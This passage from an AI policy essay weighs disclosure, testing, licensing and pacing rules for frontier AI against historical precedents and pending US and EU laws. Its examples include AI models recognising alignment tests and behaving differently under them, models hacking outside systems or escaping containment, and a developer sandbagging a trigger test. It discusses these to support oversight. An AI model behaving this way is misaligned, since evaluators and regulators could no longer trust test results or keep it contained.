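In an ordinary shakeout, firms that lose money eventually leave the industry. A government may prevent an AI developer from leaving if it considers the company a strategic asset, and it may also penalise a healthy company that it can't control.

In February 2026, the US government formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026). Anthropic challenged the decision in court the following month. Grogan argues that governments will increasingly prefer open-weight models for national security, because a supplier can't withdraw a model once the government holds the weights. That preference would give states a reason to support open developers even if those developers were unprofitable.

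Grogan also claims that large-scale pretraining no longer gives developers a lasting advantage. OpenAI's pretraining has improved since then, which makes the claim harder to believe, but the argument about government control doesn't depend on it.

International rivalry gives governments a reason to postpone rules that would slow their own companies. In October, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). According to the vice president's remarks, reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

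China has regulated some AI earlier than the United States. Since August 2023, it has required many providers of public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Chinese organisations still overtook American ones on Hugging Face, with 17.1% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8%. But the rule is weak evidence about the effects of safety regulation, because it also covers political content and applies to services inside China.

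State support is the least novel of the five breaks. Congress rescued Chrysler with up to $1.5 billion in loan guarantees in 1979, long after the American car industry's shakeout, and the government rescued both Chrysler and General Motors thirty years later. In August 2025, it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel.

Such ties would make a shakeout a less reliable guide for regulators, because unprofitable developers could survive for years. They also create a conflict of interest like that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. This is a reason to pass safety rules before a government becomes a developer's owner or main customer. But a government that fears losing a technological race will be reluctant to pass them at any stage. The action against Anthropic showed, though, that officials can act against a developer under existing laws.

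### Accidents too large to learn from

Five of the nine American safety rules examined earlier followed a sudden disaster. After each disaster, the country was still able to hold hearings and make later boats and medicines safer. If an AI failure killed much of humanity or permanently ended human control, nobody would be able to do this.

Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and the government will regulate it only after one happens. The chance of at least one disaster within 30 years is 45%. Regulation that follows a steamboat explosion comes too late for the victims, but it can prevent other explosions. If the disaster is irreversible, waiting for it means a 45% chance that regulation will come too late to help.

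People could learn the same lesson from smaller, less harmful failures, and AI has begun to produce them. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The official response came the same day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House after the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. The accord called for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but left the companies to police themselves.

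Amodei signed the accord and called it only "a start". Like the steamboat explosion of 1824, small AI accidents may provide a warning without leading to a law in time.

Tests can find some dangers before an accident, but AI models may behave differently when tested. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study that compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) with 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the test environment looked fake. A good result is less reassuring if the model can recognise the test. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, but nobody can safely test for catastrophic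 AI behaviour by letting it happen in the real world.

Genetic engineering offers a precedent for acting before the first accident. In 1974, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict safety guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than feared. This may show that early rules work well when they are easy to loosen, or that experts overestimate new dangers. Either way, the pause involved a small scientific community with much less money at stake than AI developers have today.

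The argument from catastrophe justifies early rules only where someone can describe a plausible path to irreversible harm. Otherwise it would justify restricting almost any invention, since people can imagine a disaster from most of them. A model that breaks into outside computer systems is a much better reason for concern than a general fear of the unknown. Governments can still learn from experience with ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot's bad tax advice.

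### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor think that claims of such breaks mostly exaggerate how unusual AI is. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their central claim is that a technology changes society as fast as people and organisations adopt it, and that adoption is much slower than invention.

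Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, for example, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and reached about half only around 1920. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large motor. The bigger gains came when they redesigned their buildings around many small ones. If AI spreads similarly, regulators have decades to observe its effects, and many rules can wait.

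Tests on real work support part of this argument. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own research organisation, and the two best models averaged 65% against the standard expected of employees. They note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed an automated test. Narayanan writes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet ship new versions only moderately faster and still need people.

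Spending on AI fits the argument less well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Customers can use AI through computers and networks they already own, whereas electricity required new power lines and factories. But revenue measures what customers pay, not how much they have changed the way they work, so spending on AI can grow quickly while its effects grow slowly.

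The departures also differ in how much they depend on adoption. Fast model releases matter less if hospitals and schools take years to use each new ability. Automated research is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because AI developers would be the ones adopting it and they are already among the heaviest users of AI. Narayanan (2026) acknowledges this exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*. He considers the normal-technology framework correct unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, although he doesn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

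Slow adoption offers the least protection against misuse. A criminal can download an open-weight model and use it to attack a hospital the same week, without having to reorganise a company first. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the best defences lie outside the model, such as using AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. That would help, but the hospital still has to install the fixes, and it may do so as slowly as it adopts other technology.

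## Which safety measures suit which phase

Different parts of the AI industry are in different phases. Most developers build on the same kind of neural network, but the design of agents is still unsettled, and there are already few leading companies. A safety measure can therefore suit one part of the industry and fail in another, depending largely on what a regulator has to know before using it.

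| Instrument | What the regulator needs first | Earliest phase in which it usually works |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A way to decide which companies to cover | Fluid |
| Incident reporting | A definition of an incident and staff to read the reports | Fluid |
| Public testing capacity | Access to models and people who can test them | Fluid |
| Liability | Courts that can trace harm to a company | Fluid, but stronger later |
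| Performance standard | A test that people trust | Transitional |
| Licence or certificate | A trusted test and an agreed pass mark | Transitional, sometimes earlier |
| Design standard | A design that most producers will keep | Specific |
| Limit on pace | A measure of scale, capability or time | Any |

### While designs vary

In the fluid phase, a regulator can't specify what a safe product looks like, but it can make companies reveal what they know. Disclosure and incident reporting work for any design and produce the evidence needed for stricter rules later. For example, the first federal statistics on railway accidents came out a few years before Congress required safer brakes and couplers.

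*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as a way to gather evidence about safety practices. Lawmakers risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act too soon and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices so that government bodies can check their claims.

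This arrangement is of little use if nobody does the checking. In the 1830s, the Franklin Institute did excellent research on boiler explosions, but it reached few people on the rivers. California could have a similar problem if it collected incident reports without enough experts to pick out the serious ones. A government should therefore start hiring and training testers early, because they will be useful whatever rules come later and can't be trained quickly in an emergency.

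Incident reporting also works better when people can report a near miss without fear of punishment. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Like a pilot who fears a penalty, an AI developer has a reason to keep quiet about a model that escaped from a test environment but harmed nobody.

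Liability doesn't require a settled design, because courts assess harm after it happens. But early on, nobody knows what reasonable care requires. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, adds that it can be hard to separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company using it. Insurers also have little past data for pricing the risk.

Some companies would like compliance with a safety law to protect them from lawsuits. Amodei opposes this, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. An early rule will probably miss some dangers, and a company that could escape liability just by following it would have less reason to look for them.

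### As measurement improves

Performance standards become possible at different times for different dangers, because each standard needs a reliable test. Testers can already check whether a model can break into a practice network, or whether an agent can escape its closed training environment. They have no equally reliable test of whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, partly because models can often recognise a test. A regulator could therefore set a standard for containment now but require only disclosure about alignment.

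Lorica is cautious about new AI regulation but thinks requirements for secure training are the least controversial of the current proposals. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access. OpenAI now cuts off live internet access, uses several layers of isolation and has its strongest models attack the defences. A performance standard would require companies to keep agents contained but let each company choose how.

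Someone independent has to run the tests. Lorica warns against copying credit rating agencies, which took payment from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top ratings to many bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Steamboat inspectors had a similar conflict of interest under the 1838 law because boat owners paid them. Lorica prefers the model of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products for fire risk in the 1890s with support from insurers. The insurers wanted honest results because they had to pay for fire damage.

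California has begun to build an AI testing industry. It recently enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. How independent these assessors and auditors are in practice will depend largely on who chooses and pays them.

### Once a design is stable

Design standards work best late in an industry's life cycle. The steamboat law of 1852 could specify a pressure for a boiler of a given width and thickness because most boats used similar boilers. An equally specific law about attention layers would be a mistake while hybrid networks are spreading.

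Written reasoning may be an exception to the approach of waiting for the market to settle before regulating. If developers switched to networks that reason internally, monitors would have no written reasoning to read, and by waiting, lawmakers may let the industry settle on a design that nobody can monitor. They could require that monitors catch a given share of deliberately planted misbehaviour, without prescribing a type of network.

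Regulators can sometimes license a technology before its design stabilises. American officials could certify aircraft under the 1926 law, while designs still varied, because they could test a wing's strength. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, had to rely on judgement. Officials licensing AI today would have good tests for hacking ability but would have to rely mostly on judgement about loss of control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government power to block models but concedes that contested judgement calls are unavoidable in the current state of risk assessment. Companies can gain more by lobbying officials when decisions depend more on judgement.

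### The gap between research and investment

In a 1992 talk to internet engineers, David Clark, one of the internet's chief architects, made a well-known argument about when to write technical standards. He drew two humps on a graph and called them elephants. The first was the burst of research on a new technology, and the second was the burst of investment. He argued that the time to write a standard is between them, and that if the gap is too short, the elephants crush the people writing it. Before the gap, engineers don't understand the technology well enough, and after it, companies have spent too much on their own methods to change.

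Clark's example was computer networking. International committees began work on a set of standards called OSI in 1977 and published its basic model in 1984. By then, the American research network ARPANET had switched to the rival TCP/IP protocols, which the internet still uses. Starting in 1990, the US government required its agencies to buy OSI products, but it dropped the requirement five years later because TCP/IP had become dominant.

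In AI, the periods of heavy research and heavy investment overlap. Developers have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, while researchers are still changing models' attention mechanisms, training and reasoning. If Clark's argument that standards should be written between the two periods applied fully, there might never be a good time to write a standard for the whole product.

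But safety rules differ from network protocols in ways that weaken the argument. Much of the investment is in chips and data centres, which can run many kinds of AI model, so a safety test doesn't make them worthless. A protocol also usually depends on companies choosing to adopt it, whereas a law can compel them after they have invested. This can be slow. American railways did not have to comply fully with the 1893 brake and coupler law until 1900.

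There may still be time to set an early technical standard for AI agents, which are probably the best case for one. Companies have already adopted a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, and a similar standard could specify how an agent identifies itself, records its actions and stops on command. These features would be fairly cheap to add now, but much more expensive once thousands of businesses had built systems around agents without them.

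### What governments have adopted so far

The enacted laws mostly use instruments that suit the fluid phase, while many of the proposals from late 2026 go further.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure and incident reporting |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Disclosure and incident reporting |
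| Illinois's frontier AI law | Enacted | Disclosure and incident reporting |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025 | Disclosure, testing and incident reporting |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations | State standards, outside testing, shutdown orders and a cap on self-improvement |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | House bill | Independent evaluation and power to block models |
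| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Licence before release |
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft | Government testing, binding standards, liability and limits on pace |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. The three state laws that the American Enterprise Institute compared all allow for a later federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) reports that a developer can meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. This reduces the risk that an early state rule will interfere with a better national one.

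The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Much of the detail is in a separate code of practice, which officials can revise more easily than the Act.

Other parts of the Act have proved harder to apply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. For AI built into regulated products, the proposed deadline was August 2028. The proposal did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which is consistent with the idea that disclosure and testing can start before detailed standards exist.

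California's November recommendations would go well beyond SB 53. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this work began with a September order, which followed incidents involving rogue AI and revived parts of a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

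*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argues that the states offer the best chance of fast action. In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. But even a quick vote might not produce a quick rule, because most laws the state passes in 2027 will take effect in January 2028. An urgent law can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

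### The bills in Congress

Federal proposals became much stricter during 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act followed in July, with audits, incident reporting and duties that increased with the developer's size. The bill was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards.

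According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by December none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet official standards. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, grow.

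The SAFE AI Act uses measures that regulators can carry out now, since a government evaluator can start learning inside a company before anyone has written a good standard. But most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to proceed, so Democrats would still need a few Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Democrats to push for a bill but notes that the White House may be unreceptive.

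A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Such arrangements are quick to set up, but a president can also drop them quickly. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law.

### Limiting the pace

A limit on pace doesn't require a stable product design, because it restricts how fast AI changes. In theory, a speed limit that adapts to new evidence also gives the best worst-case guarantee. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. The signatories wanted governments to have the option of slowing down later, which governments currently lack, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

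*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader pacing of the frontier. The government could block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk were unacceptable. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones.

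A waiting period partly avoids the problem of defining recursive self-improvement. Lorica asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training program, or only an agent that also runs experiments and selects the best results. A waiting period would apply to both agents if they used the new model. Regulators would still have to decide when a model was "significantly" more capable, and a company might split one large improvement into several small ones to avoid the rule. Embedded evaluators could help catch this because they would see how the company used its models.

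Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also voluntarily wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

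OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But perplexity reflects little of what a model gains from later training or from reasoning longer, so a company could stay below the limit while its product became much more dangerous. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

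### How much time pacing would buy

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimated the effects of Anthropic's steps and Amodei's proposed law. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
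| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

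Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and the estimates for waiting periods assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they come from the same model.

The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. A waiting period has a limited effect for a similar reason. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model makes research k times as fast as the old one did. A wait of W days then costs

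W × (1 − 1/k) days

If each model speeds up research by 25%, a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days per generation, or 120 days over ten generations. If each model doubles the speed of research, the delay is 30 days per generation. These figures assume that each generation takes longer than the wait. If new models arrived every 30 days, researchers subject to a 60-day wait would always be about two generations behind. The rule would therefore slow progress most when AI research was accelerating fastest, which is when a speed limit would be most useful.

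Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so the wait is very short by his own standard. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day wait would gain only about four months.

Besides the calendar delay, a 60-day wait could give evaluators time to test a model before it helps build the next one, and they might find a problem that justifies a longer delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If their research succeeds, that could matter more than a few days' delay.

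Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than the American lead over China allows, and therefore favours pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. The proposed waiting periods are far too short if Lifland is right. If Amodei is right, they might leave enough time for the most important checks, but a long pause could give up large benefits and let authoritarian states take the lead.

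### Triggers and fixed dates

Lawmakers can write a rule to tighten on a fixed date or after a trigger, such as a model passing a test of hacking ability. Triggers suit a technology whose progress is hard to predict, because a fixed date may come long before or long after a danger appears. But a trigger works only if officials can act soon enough once it occurs.

In the earlier example, a model becomes dangerous once it can do a month of skilled work, about 167 hours, and task length doubles every four months. If a regulator could act within a month, the trigger could be set at about 140-hour tasks. With an 18-month delay like the one in the SAFE AI Act, the trigger would have to be set at about 7 hours, a level that models had passed by early 2026. The danger level is invented, but the example shows why a trigger needs powers that are already in force.

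Companies may also try to influence a trigger. In 1984, the US government ordered car makers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts, but said it would drop the order if states with two-thirds of the population passed suitable seat-belt laws by April 1989. The car makers funded a campaign for such laws. Many states passed seat-belt laws, but too few of those laws met the government's conditions, so the order stood. The campaign probably saved lives by getting more people to wear belts. A company that trained its model to do badly on a test used as a trigger would provide no such benefit.

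Rules also differ in what they require when a test is inconclusive. A rule that tightens only after evidence of danger lets the developer continue, while OpenAI's proposed thresholds would require the developer to stop until it could show that its safeguards were adequate. The stricter approach makes sense for irreversible harm, but it would be excessive for a chatbot's ordinary mistakes, because developers can rarely prove that a product is safe in every use.

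Fixed dates are harder to manipulate and give companies time to plan. They also protect a rule from officials who keep finding reasons to postpone it, as happened with airbags. A law can combine a fixed date with a triggering condition. The European Commission's 2025 proposal would have started the high-risk rules once the necessary standards were ready, but no later than a fixed date. A frontier AI law could similarly require outside testing from a set date, or earlier if a model passed a danger threshold.

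### The case for existing law

Lorica usually prefers to apply existing laws to AI in each industry. A medical regulator already knows how to judge whether a diagnostic tool harms patients, and a bank regulator knows what unfair lending looks like. Their rules mostly concern results, so they can still work if AI systems stop using transformers. They also apply now, without new legislation from Congress. A new AI regulator would have to learn about hospitals, banks and schools from scratch, and might repeat or contradict rules that companies already follow.

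The argument for relying on existing law is strong for most everyday uses of AI. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the customer's loss matters much more than the chatbot's underlying network. Existing law also reduces the harm from regulating too early, since officials can adapt rules they have already tested on other products.

Sector regulation works less well for dangers that arise before an AI system has a customer. When a developer uses an unreleased model to build the next one, no medical or banking regulator is responsible for it. A sector regulator also can't recall an open-weight model that someone is using to attack computer networks. Lorica's own recommendations address part of this gap. They include secure training environments, reports of serious incidents involving internal models, and access for independent evaluators, all of which apply to frontier developers whatever industry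 their customers are in.
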